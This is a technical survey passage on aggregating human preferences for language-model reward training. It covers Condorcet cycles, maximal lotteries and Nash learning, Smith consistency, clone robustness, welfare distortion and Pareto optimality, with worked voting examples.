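These figures compare the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with its majority-based version on real reward models. With 500 test pairs, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The figures are not violation rates, because annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so no reward could have agreed with every annotator.

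Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, which are unanimous apart from ties. For these pairs, they report how strongly the reward model favoured whichever response it scored higher. On MultiPref, the average was 79% after training on majority votes and 67% after training on every vote. They do not report how often the model favoured the response the annotators had rejected. That share would be close to a held-out rate of PO violations, and it could be calculated from their models and data.

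## Condorcet cycles and methods that output probabilities

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) places no constraint on a rule when the majorities form a cycle, and no scalar reward can reproduce a cycle. How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur. Some researchers avoid the problem by replacing the single ranking with a model trained to choose among several responses, with probabilities that depend on the majorities.

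### How often majorities cycle

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the paper's model, called the Luce model, voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. Each response has a positive weight, and a voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which voting theorists call impartial culture.

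With at least three voters and weights within fixed limits, the chance of a cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. For example, if three voters rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 1 in 18, contain a cycle. If they rank 100 responses at random, those responses contain 33 separate groups of three. The chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^33, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one cycle among the 100 responses is at least about 85%.

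Condorcet winners also become rare as the number of responses, n, grows, though more slowly. With m voters, the chance that one exists shrinks roughly like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For three voters this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses cuts the chance to about a tenth. For any even number of voters it is 1/n.

Liu and colleagues checked this rate by simulation. They gave one response a weight of 1 to 1.65 and every other response a weight of 1, with three to six voters and 100 to 400 responses. Across a million trials per setting, the chance that that one response beat every other fell at the predicted rate. In their only simulation of cycles, which used three responses, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produced a cycle. This agrees with the exact value of 1/16 in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*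 (2012).

Under the Luce model, a voter prefers a response with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂ with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with rewards ln λ₁ and ln λ₂. In a large population of such voters, the response with the larger weight wins each majority, so majorities cannot cycle, and the standard loss recovers the right rewards. The cycles come from sampling, because Liu and colleagues fix the number of voters while the number of responses grows, so many responses are nearly tied and a few voters decide each pair almost by chance. Their theorems therefore support their conclusion that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences for the majorities of a small panel, but not for the population from which the panel came.

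### Cycles among real voters

Real voters also share reasons and values, so their rankings are not independent draws. Liu and colleagues relax independence only for a minority of voters. In a panel of seven, for example, two voters can hold any rankings, even coordinated ones, and a Condorcet winner still becomes rare.

If the voters' weight vectors lie symmetrically around a central vector, at least half of the voters agree with that vector on each pair. A large population's majorities then follow a single linear reward and have no cycles. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes a similar result for voters who prefer candidates close to their own position. A population with normally distributed positions has no cycles, but cycles can occur in small samples from it, and they become more common as the sample shrinks.

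Data from elections and polls fit this pattern. *BallotRank* (2026) covers US ranked-choice elections, with an average of 719 voters per candidate, and polls from a free online voting service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) uses a broader collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations with 15 voters positioned in a space.

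| Data | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 538 US ranked-choice elections | 99.63% |
| 22,309 online polls | 73.62% |
| Mixed real-world collection | 86% |
| City rankings within that collection | 37% |
| Simulation, 3 options | 98% |
| Simulation, 50 options | 59% |

Ties explain part of the shortfall. In the mixed collection, another 8% of elections have an unbeaten candidate that ties with at least one rival. In the remaining 6%, every candidate loses to some rival, so there must be a cycle. For city rankings, the figure is 35%. The share of elections in which PMC doesn't constrain the output is higher still, because the candidates below a Condorcet winner can form a cycle.

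Human feedback on model responses probably resembles the polls more than the elections, since it involves few voters and many similar options. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that near ties make cycles much more likely under impartial culture. However, cycles among nearly equal responses do little harm, because any of those responses would be an acceptable choice.

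Nobody seems to have published how often human majority preferences over model responses form cycles, and much of the available data could not show this. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The "preferred" answer in those comparisons is the one with the higher vote score, and preferences derived this way cannot form cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on 216 to 363 cycles per dataset, but it constructs them by switching criteria, for instance comparing one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The rankings in the Habermas Machine dataset would allow a direct count of majority cycles.

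### Maximal lotteries

Let M(a,b) be the majority margin w(a,b) − w(b,a), which is positive if a beats b. A lottery assigns a probability to each response. Suppose two players each choose a lottery and draw a response from it. If the first player draws a and the second draws b, the first wins M(a,b) from the second. A maximal lottery has an expected margin of at least zero against every lottery, so it is an equilibrium strategy of this game. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing the idea in the 1960s and Fishburn with developing it in 1984.

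Take 20 voters, of whom three rank a b c, nine rank b c a, four rank c a b and four rank a c b. Candidate a beats b by 11–9, b beats c by 12–8 and c beats a by 13–7. The margins around the cycle are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In a three-way cycle, the lottery must break even against each response:

- Against a: 0.3p(c) − 0.1p(b) = 0
- Against b: 0.1p(a) − 0.2p(c) = 0
- Against c: 0.2p(b) − 0.3p(a) = 0

The solution gives probability 1/3 to a, 1/2 to b and 1/6 to c. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The Borda scores are 0.9 for a and 1.05 for both b and c, and the Copeland scores are all equal.

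A maximal lottery always gives a Condorcet winner probability 1. Suppose a beats every rival and a lottery gives some probability to other responses. Against an opponent who always plays a, the lottery ties when it draws a and loses otherwise, so its expected margin is negative and it is not maximal. In the five-voter profile, where three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, the maximal lottery always picks a.

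A maximal lottery also satisfies unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers a to b, it gives b probability zero. This is because a does at least as well as b against every response and strictly better against b itself, so any lottery that includes b would lose to the same lottery with b's probability moved to a.

Small changes in the electorate can change the lottery abruptly. If the margin of a over b in the 20-voter example shrinks towards zero while the other margins stay the same, the probabilities approach 40% for a, 60% for b and zero for c. Once b has any lead over a, it becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps to 100%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses lotteries to compare AI models, responds to this sensitivity by optimising the worst case over a set of plausible populations.

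Near-copies can have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates are harmless but that approximate ones can change the lottery, however close they are. For example, if a near-copy of the Condorcet winner beats the original by 51% to 49% and also beats every other response, all the probability moves to the copy, a change that a user would hardly notice.

### Training by self-play

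*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a way to train a language model towards such an equilibrium. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. Because it doesn't score each response separately, a preference model can represent a cycle.

The language model's policy, meaning its probabilities for the possible responses, then competes with a second policy to produce the preferred response. A win rate is half the margin plus one half, so this is the same game as before. Halpern and colleagues point out that the equilibrium is the maximal lottery when there is one prompt, finitely many responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Linear programming can find this lottery for a short list of responses. For open-ended text, developers use self-play, in which the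 policy competes with its own output and training favours the responses that win more often.

The five-voter profile shows how this corrects the Borda result. Suppose the policy starts with equal chances for a, b and c. Counting a response against itself as half a win, b wins 63% of the time, a 57% and c 30%, so b gains the most probability at first. But b's lead depends on beating c, which keeps losing probability. The win rate of a exceeds that of b by 0.1 − 0.5p(c), so a moves ahead once c falls below 20%, and the policy eventually converges on a. Ordinary reward modelling computes its Borda scores against a fixed set of rivals, so b stays ahead.

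The choice of opponent therefore matters. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a parameter that ranges from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (a fixed opponent). At 1, a response's win rate is again a Borda score, weighted by how often the opponent produces each rival response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tests 0, 1 and six values between them.

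### What the penalty changes

In practice, each player also pays a penalty of τ times its divergence from the original model. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who choose better options more often but not always. At this equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to

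(its probability under the original model) × e^(win rate against the policy / τ)

This has the same form as the ideal RLHF solution, with a win rate in place of the reward.

A large τ keeps the policy close to the original model, so the win rates are close to Borda scores against that model's responses. If the original model gives the three answers equal probability in the five-voter profile, the policy's most likely answer is b when τ is above about 0.43 and a when τ is below it. At τ = 0.1, the policy's probabilities are 64% for a, 31% for b and 5% for c. The guarantee that a Condorcet winner receives probability 1 therefore holds only in the limit as τ goes to zero.

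*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tried values from 0.005 to 0.02 and settled on 0.008, which would give response a almost all the probability. Even at 0.008, a response that wins narrowly may not receive almost all the probability. With only two responses, a 60–40 majority multiplies the winner's original odds by about 270,000, but a 51–49 majority multiplies them by only 3.5.

### The "Jackpot!" experiments

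Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that Nash learning and its variants "emulate" maximal lotteries. Specifically, their Theorem 1 shows that if training solves the two-player problem exactly, with indifference counted as half a preference, the resulting policy is the maximal lottery over all possible responses up to some length. Data on which response people chose are enough if indifferent people pick at random. The theorem does not guarantee that training a neural network will reach the exact solution.

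Their experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and a single question about its favourite colour. For each experiment, they drew 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population. They trained one copy by standard RLHF and another by Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), a variant of Nash learning, without penalising drift in either case. SPO samples several answers from the current policy and rewards each by its average win rate against the others.

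The first population happens to match the five-voter profile, with blue as a, red as b and green as c.

| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blue-red-green, 2 red-green-blue | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Same voters, without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three-way cycle with equal margins | Green, always | About 33% each |

The RLHF results follow the Borda scores. The scores tie in the cycle, so any small chance variation in training can decide the winner, and the choice of green was arbitrary.

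These experiments confirm the theory, but in a setting simple enough that this result was likely. SPO received the vote shares directly from a table of the three colours, so the experiments did not test whether a neural preference model would learn them. To help with training, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also made 10% of each SPO batch a uniform sample of the three colour words, but it would not be possible to sample uniformly from all the possible answers to an open question.

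They present the first two rows as evidence that SPO satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the choice between two options not to depend on a third. Adding green reverses RLHF's choice between red and blue but leaves SPO's unchanged. But maximal lotteries do not have this property in general. In the 20-voter example, a beats b and would receive probability 1 if c were unavailable. Adding c reduces a's probability to 1/3 and raises b's from 0 to 1/2, although no voter has changed how they rank a and b.

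A narrower property does hold, which is that a maximal lottery stays maximal after a new response is added exactly when that response does not beat the lottery on average. Green loses to both red and blue, so it meets this condition. For the general claim, Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely on a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt, which uses a version of independence for people's preferences over lotteries. Under certain restrictions on those preferences, the maximal lotteries rule is the only one that satisfies this version of independence, respects unanimity and treats all voters alike.

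### Smith consistency

Smith consistency extends Condorcet consistency to profiles without a Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. A method is Smith consistent if it gives probability only to members of this set.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider the Smith set more relevant to language models than a single winner. No single summary of the French Revolution is likely to beat every other, but there may be a group of good summaries that majorities prefer to any summary outside it.

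Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning without a penalty is Smith consistent when no pair is tied, and that it mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. The mixture can leave out members of the Smith set. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives probability 1/3 to each of three and zero to the fourth.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask what happens if the payoff is some function Ψ of the vote share t instead of the share itself. This covers errors in the preference model too, since a learned share is a distorted version of the true one. They find that the game is:

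- Condorcet consistent exactly when Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above one half and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below it.
- Smith consistent exactly when, in addition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, provided that Ψ is continuous at one half.

A preference model that correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in every pair is therefore enough for Condorcet consistency, even if it estimates the size of the majorities poorly. Smith consistency also requires the model's two estimates for a pair, one for each order of the responses, to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

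For example, suppose three responses form a cycle of 65–35 majorities, and each beats a fourth response by 53–47. For each pair in the cycle, the preference model estimates that the majority's choice wins 55% of the time when it comes first, and that the other response wins 25% of the time when it comes first. An equal mixture of the three then appears to win only 43% of the time against itself, while the fourth response appears to win 47% of the time against the mixture. The equilibrium always chooses the fourth response, although a majority prefers each of the other three to it. Developers can avoid this by averaging the model's estimates over both orders.

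The log-odds payoff ln(t/(1 − t)) also meets both conditions. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes exactly, this payoff is the difference between two rewards, and the game reduces to ordinary RLHF. Shi and colleagues show that the game remains Smith consistent when the model does not fit.

### Lotteries compared with Copeland rewards

Copeland's rule also ranks every member of the Smith set above every outsider, because a member beats all the outsiders, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders. The two approaches therefore differ mainly inside the set. In the 20-voter cycle, the three Copeland rewards are equal, so reinforcement learning leaves the original model's odds among the three unchanged. If that model strongly favoured c, the trained model would too. A maximal lottery instead sets the probabilities from the margins alone.

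The guarantees for a Copeland reward cover only the order of its scores, so a Condorcet winner can remain rare in the trained model's answers if the original model seldom produced it. The guarantee for Nash learning applies to the policy itself, whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy if training includes no penalty for departing from the original model. With that penalty, the original model again affects the result.

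A lottery also gives less information than a ranking. If the PMC ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c, the lottery assigns probability 1 to a and does not distinguish b from c. A reward model orders all three, which helps developers who want to filter or rank a batch of sampled responses.

The results on Nash learning resemble those for unrestricted rewards, because Liu, Maura-Rivero, Shi and their colleagues all let the policy be any distribution over responses. A real policy must handle every prompt with one set of parameters. A comparable restriction on rewards was enough to violate Pareto optimality, and these theorems do not rule out a similar failure for policies.

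## Whether a reward model should follow the majority on every pair

Majority-based losses and LCPO are based on the view that pairwise majority consistency (PMC) is desirable, but several researchers doubt that it is. The argument for PMC has three premises: people disagree for legitimate reasons, every voter counts equally, and when the pairwise majorities form a ranking, that ranking is the best summary of what the voters want.

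### The premises

PMC adds little without the first premise, because if everybody shared one reward and differed only through Bradley-Terry errors, the ordinary loss would already recover the majority ranking from enough data. One objection to PMC is that not all disagreement is legitimate. For example, most annotators might prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. But that is a reason to keep some questions out of the vote rather than to reject PMC, since Borda's rule would count the same votes for flattery.

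When the voters are people, they usually get equal votes, because any other weighting requires somebody to decide whose opinion matters more. Equal votes are harder to defend when the voters are written principles. Suppose helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness have one vote each. PMC then favours a response that is slightly more helpful and slightly more honest than another, even if it is far more harmful. Developers could give harmlessness more weight, but once it has over half the total, the other two principles have no effect under PMC.

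The argument for the third premise is that any ranking other than the PMC ranking puts some pair of neighbours in the order that most voters reject, and swapping those two would please a majority without moving anything else. Xiao and colleagues hold that a good rule should satisfy at least one of PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. Voting on each pair can also remove the incentive to lie, as Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* for the case where a separate vote settles each two-option question. That guarantee does not automatically carry over to a reward model, which has to fit all the votes with one ranking.

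Most critics attack the third premise, because majority results omit how close each vote was, what the losing side wanted and how much anyone cared.

### When 51% becomes 49%

Suppose 51% of voters rank four responses a b c d and the other 49% rank them d c b a. PMC requires the first ranking. If 2% of the voters switch to the second ranking, PMC requires that one instead, which reverses all six pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that many applications would do better to interpolate between the two groups.

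Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, study a rule that does this. It works like the ordinary Kemeny rule but squares each voter's number of reversals before summing, so one voter with six reversals adds more to the total than two voters with three each. In the example above, it picks a ranking that agrees with each group on three of the six pairs, both before and after the 2% switch.

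Lederer and colleagues' main example is a hotel website where a user gives 60% of the weight to price, 30% to reviews and 10% to location. The ordinary Kemeny rule would sort by price alone, while the squared rule lets good reviews make up for a higher price. For six real hotels, the price and review rankings disagreed on ten pairs, and with 70% of the weight on price the squared rule followed the price ranking on seven of them. They accept that majority rule suits elections and the search for a single true ranking, but they consider it unsuitable when friends rank restaurants.

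Defenders of PMC can reply that the whole ranking flips at once only if the voters form two opposed blocs. If opinions are more varied, majorities on different pairs change at different times. They can also reply that PMC constrains only the order of the rewards, so a reward model could satisfy it and still give nearly equal rewards to two responses that split the voters evenly.

The majority-based loss does not use this freedom. For two responses and a penalty of λ = 0.1, it sets the reward gap at about 2.1 whatever the size of the majority. With β at 5, if support for a response fell from 51% to 49%, the odds would change from about 40,000 to 1 in its favour to about 40,000 to 1 against it. Under the ordinary loss, they would change from 1.2 to 1 in favour to 1.2 to 1 against.

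The second reply has a limitation when rewards are linear. If PMC applies to every direction in the embedding space, θ must point along the larger bloc's weights. For θ to change smoothly as voters switch sides, it would have to be zero at an even split, because no other vector can be the limit of both blocs' directions. All responses would then receive the same reward, even in pairs where both blocs prefer the same response. So at an even split, a linear reward that satisfies PMC must either change abruptly or fail to reflect the preferences both blocs share.

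The squared Kemeny rule depends on how many of each voter's pairwise preferences the ranking reverses, so single comparisons from different people aren't enough to apply it. Principles are easier to use as voters than people are, because a language model can apply each principle to every pair.

### Answering in proportion

If people vote three to two for one response over another, Xiao and colleagues would have a model give the majority's response 60% of the time and the other response 40% of the time, so that the minority's preference still counts.

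Their preference matching axiom generalises this. If a set of probabilities reproduces the vote shares on every pair, so that p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)) = w(a,b), the rule must return it. Such probabilities exist exactly when a Bradley-Terry model fits the votes perfectly. The ordinary reward meets the axiom if the language model produces each response with probability proportional to e^r. Reinforcement learning usually favours the majority more than this. With β at 5 and equal starting chances, it turns a 60–40 vote into an 88–12 split.

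A second axiom, preference equivalence, requires equal probabilities for responses in symmetrical positions, such as the three in a Condorcet cycle. The published definition is too broad. Under it, two responses count as equally preferred if swapping their names gives an equivalent profile, and two profiles count as equivalent if any renaming turns one into the other. A swap is itself a renaming, so every pair qualifies and every response would need the same probability. A workable version would require a renaming that turns one response into the other and leaves the profile unchanged.

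For votes that no Bradley-Terry model fits, Xiao and colleagues propose an axiom called group preference matching. They divide the voters into groups whose votes a Bradley-Terry model does fit, find the matching probabilities for each group, and average them in proportion to group size to get a target distribution p. They prove that the ordinary loss can fail this axiom, and suggest replacing w(a,b) in the loss with p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)).

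They also state that every valid grouping gives the same answer, but this can fail with only two voters. If one ranks the responses a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly, so treating the voters as one group gives each response a third. Treating them as separate groups gives a and c half each and b nothing. Preference matching requires the first answer, but in practice Xiao and colleagues recommend the second, which is each response's share of first places.

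Choosing each response with probability equal to its share of first places is the same as letting a randomly chosen voter decide, which voting theorists call random dictatorship. Pairwise comparisons don't determine those shares. Two voters with the rankings a b c and c b a split evenly on every pair, and so do two voters with the rankings b a c and c a b, but the first places go to a and c in the first case and to b and c in the second.

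Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, get as close as pairwise data allow them to. They add two axioms to monotonicity and Pareto efficiency:

- Population-proportional alignment requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction α of its share of first places. The fraction can vary with the profile.
- Population-bounded manipulability limits the probability that a group can win for its favourite by misreporting. The limit rises in a straight line with the group's size and reaches 1 only if the group is the whole population.

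Their method scores each response by its lowest share of the vote against any rival. This score can't be below the response's share of first-place rankings, because everyone who ranks a response first votes for it in every comparison. The method then gives each response a probability proportional to its score. When three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, the scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the model answers a 60% of the time and b 40%, which are also their shares of first-place rankings.

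It also assigns the highest probability to any Condorcet winner, because only a Condorcet winner has a worst result above one half. In the earlier profile, with two ballots of b a c, two of c a b and one of a b c, the Condorcet winner a gets 43% and b and c get 29% each, although only one of the five ballots ranks a first. Kim and colleagues prove that no method satisfies both proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency, but they define the latter as giving the Condorcet winner probability 1. The dispute is therefore largely about how much probability the majority's favourite should get. Strict proportionality to first places does conflict with PMC itself, since a would come last in this profile.

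In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choice beat a random film 77.8% of the time and Nash learning's choice 77.1%, but both had an α of zero. The proportional method had an α of 0.49 and a win rate of 59.9%. A setting that favours responses whose worst results are better gradually moves the method's figures towards RLHF's. At a moderate value of that setting, the average gain from misreporting was below 0.001, compared with 0.061 for RLHF and 0.012 for Nash learning.

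Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on preferences from GPT-4.1. For answers in different styles, the proportional method had an α of 0.50, against 0.38 for DPO. For answers at different levels of expertise, it had 0.14 against 0.13. Its win rates were about one point lower than DPO's. These differences are small, and larger gains in α may be hard to get because, with M responses, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

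Proportional answers suit fewer users on average than the majority's answer does. If a user is equally likely to be any of Xiao and colleagues' five voters, the majority's answer suits them 60% of the time, while the 60–40 mixture suits them 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The mixture is fairer to the minority, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model should explain how to make a poison. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose protecting minorities differently, by maximising total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. That requires developers to estimate each person's or group's preferences separately.

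### Near-duplicate responses

How many ways a language model words the same answer should not decide which answer wins. PMC helps with this whenever the majorities form a ranking, because adding copies of one response leaves the majorities between the others unchanged, and the others keep their order. Copeland's rule keeps that order even if the copies beat one another in a cycle, because each of the other responses still beats everything that a response ranked below it beats.

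Borda's rule lacks this protection. In the profile with three ballots ranking a b c and two ranking b c a, b leads a by 1.4 to 1.2. If the data contain four equivalent versions of b instead of one, a leads each of them by 3.0 to 2.9.

When the majorities form a cycle, copies can change Copeland's ranking as well. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so each has a score of 1. Replacing c with three copies raises b's score to 3 and leaves a's at 1. Copeland's rule now ranks b above a, although a majority prefers a to b.

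In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define robustness to approximate clones. This requires that adding a response close enough to an existing one leaves all the old rewards almost unchanged and gives both responses almost the same reward. They prove that the ordinary loss with a penalty on large rewards does not meet this requirement.

Their repair gives each response a weight equal to the share of the embedding space that lies closer to it than to any other response, and multiplies the term for each pair by both responses' weights. In their example, the space is a square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and leaves the third response with 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not far above the 0.375 that the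 third response had alone, and the other two weights barely change.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and judge them in the role of annotators who cared about food, art or romance. Adding copies moved the highest average reward from romance to art under the ordinary loss, but hardly changed the averages under the weighted loss. They used one prompt and deliberately distinct topics, so the experiment does not show how often copies cause problems. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on the chosen embedding and distance, which determine what counts as a copy.

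The weighted loss is still a form of Borda's rule, with each rival counted by its weight, so it violates PMC. Developers could apply the same weights to the majority-based loss. Each response would then score the total weight of the rivals it beats, plus half its own weight. PMC would still hold, and three copies of c would count for about as much as one. But if 51% of voters preferred one wording to another, the two wordings would get clearly different rewards, which violates robustness to clones.

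### Strength of preference

Majority voting doesn't account for how strongly people prefer an option. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example where 70% of people slightly prefer one option, with a utility of 1, and the other 30% strongly dislike it, with a utility of −M. At M = 10, the option's average utility is −2.3, but it still wins under both majority vote and Borda's rule.

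They also defend following the majority when individual utilities vary symmetrically around the average, so that for every person who deviates in one way, another deviates equally in the opposite way. The majority on each pair then prefers the response with the higher average utility, so the majorities form a ranking and following PMC maximises welfare. The ordinary loss can still get this ranking wrong.

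The symmetry has to hold for a person's deviations on all responses together. The paper formally assumes symmetry only for each response separately, which is too weak. Three voters could give a, b and c utilities of (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each response's utilities are symmetric around zero, but the majorities form a cycle. The 70–30 example is not symmetric under either version, so this reply does not apply to it.

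The sign estimator chooses the reward that contradicts the fewest votes, so it is the same as the Kemeny rule. It can therefore violate Pareto optimality when rewards are linear and the population is not symmetric. In a simulation that did not assume symmetry, with artificial annotators modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

Aouad and colleagues also argue that the ordinary linear fit ignores the people who care most, but it comes close to giving everyone with strong preferences equal influence. They show that, when feature differences are normally distributed, the fit averages everyone's weight vectors after shrinking the longest ones. The shrinking only offsets the extra length. If the differences have unit variance in every direction, a person with weights of length 10 has about 1.9 times the influence of someone with weights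 of length 1, and lengths beyond 10 add almost no influence.

### How much welfare can be lost

A rule's distortion is the highest average utility that any choice could achieve, divided by the average utility of the rule's choice, in the population where this ratio is largest. If people always vote for the option they prefer, every Condorcet-consistent rule has infinite distortion, and so does Borda. Suppose 51% of people value a at 0.001 and b at zero, while 49% value b at 1 and a at zero. Majority rule picks a, although b's average utility is about 960 times as high, and this ratio grows without limit as the first group's preference gets weaker.

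*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gets finite results by assuming that people choose less consistently when they care less. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person picks a over b with probability σ(s(u(a) − u(b))), where s measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. With s = 5, the 51% in the last example choose almost at random, and b wins about 74% of the recorded votes.

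Under this assumption, a majority vote limits the possible loss. If a beats b, the average utility of b is at most R times that of a, where

R = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 5, R is about 2.5. The proof bounds the curve of choice probabilities between two straight lines, so that vote shares limit average utilities. The highest average utility of any alternative is therefore at most R times that of a Condorcet winner.

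No rule can guarantee a better factor when each person answers once. Suppose a fifth of the population values a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Then a has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08. But with s = 5, every comparison splits almost exactly in half, so the votes don't distinguish a from the others.

| Method | Without a limit on drift from the original model | With a limit |
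|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | R, about s/2 | R, about s/2 |
| Borda's rule (RLHF) | Above R, at most R²; at least about s when s is large | Can grow exponentially with s |
| Any method, one answer per person | At least R | At least R |

RLHF does worse with the limit because the original model may hardly ever produce the best response. Training then chooses among the others, whose rewards may depend mostly on comparisons with the best one. If developers also choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion has no bound for a given s.

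These results favour majorities over Borda scores, but they assume that annotators are inconsistent because their preferences are weak. If annotators make mistakes through haste instead, their errors are little evidence of how much they care.

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) assumes accurate rankings and linear utilities instead. Each voter and candidate has d non-negative features that add up to 1. The best distortion for a deterministic rule lies between the order of d² and d³, while a randomised rule can reach the order of √d, or d if it does not know the candidates' features. None of these bounds grows with the number of candidates, so adding copies of a candidate does not weaken them. With 768 features, though, √d is about 28 and d² is about 590,000, so the bounds guarantee little for a deterministic rule. Real embeddings also contain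 negative numbers, which the paper's assumptions exclude.

If each voter's weights did not have to add up to 1, one voter with a strong enough preference could outweigh everyone else, and distortion would have no limit. Even this welfare analysis therefore relies on a form of the premise that voters count equally.

### Whether unanimity is the firmer demand

Pareto optimality (PO) is much harder to dispute. If everyone prefers a to b, then a has the higher average utility, wins the majority vote, and every minority prefers it too. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify maximising a weighted sum of utilities with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes the standard axioms for choice under risk and that society is indifferent whenever everybody is. Maximising such a sum with positive weights always satisfies PO, but it can contradict a majority.

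However, PO rarely applies to a large population. If 99% of people prefer one response, the chance that a thousand randomly chosen people all prefer it is about 1 in 23,000. In the linear model, two voters with exactly opposite weights rule out any unanimous preference. PO does not require a rule to follow a 99% majority, whereas PMC does if the majorities form a ranking.

An intermediate axiom could require the output to follow only very large majorities. Among m responses, majorities larger than (m − 1)/m cannot form a cycle, because each voter's ranking must contradict at least one comparison in any cycle. Borda's rule follows every majority of that size, because a voter who prefers a to b puts a ahead by at least one place, and a voter who prefers b puts b ahead by at most m − 1 places. With ten responses, the ordinary loss with free rewards therefore follows every majority above 90%.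 With 2,000 responses, the threshold is 99.95%, which is nearly unanimity.

PO applies much more often when the voters are a few written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy call it a minimal requirement that a response get a higher reward than another if it is more helpful, more honest and more harmless. But labeling errors can still hide a unanimous preference. If a language model applies each of three principles correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, its labels will disagree on about 14% of the pairs where the principles agree.
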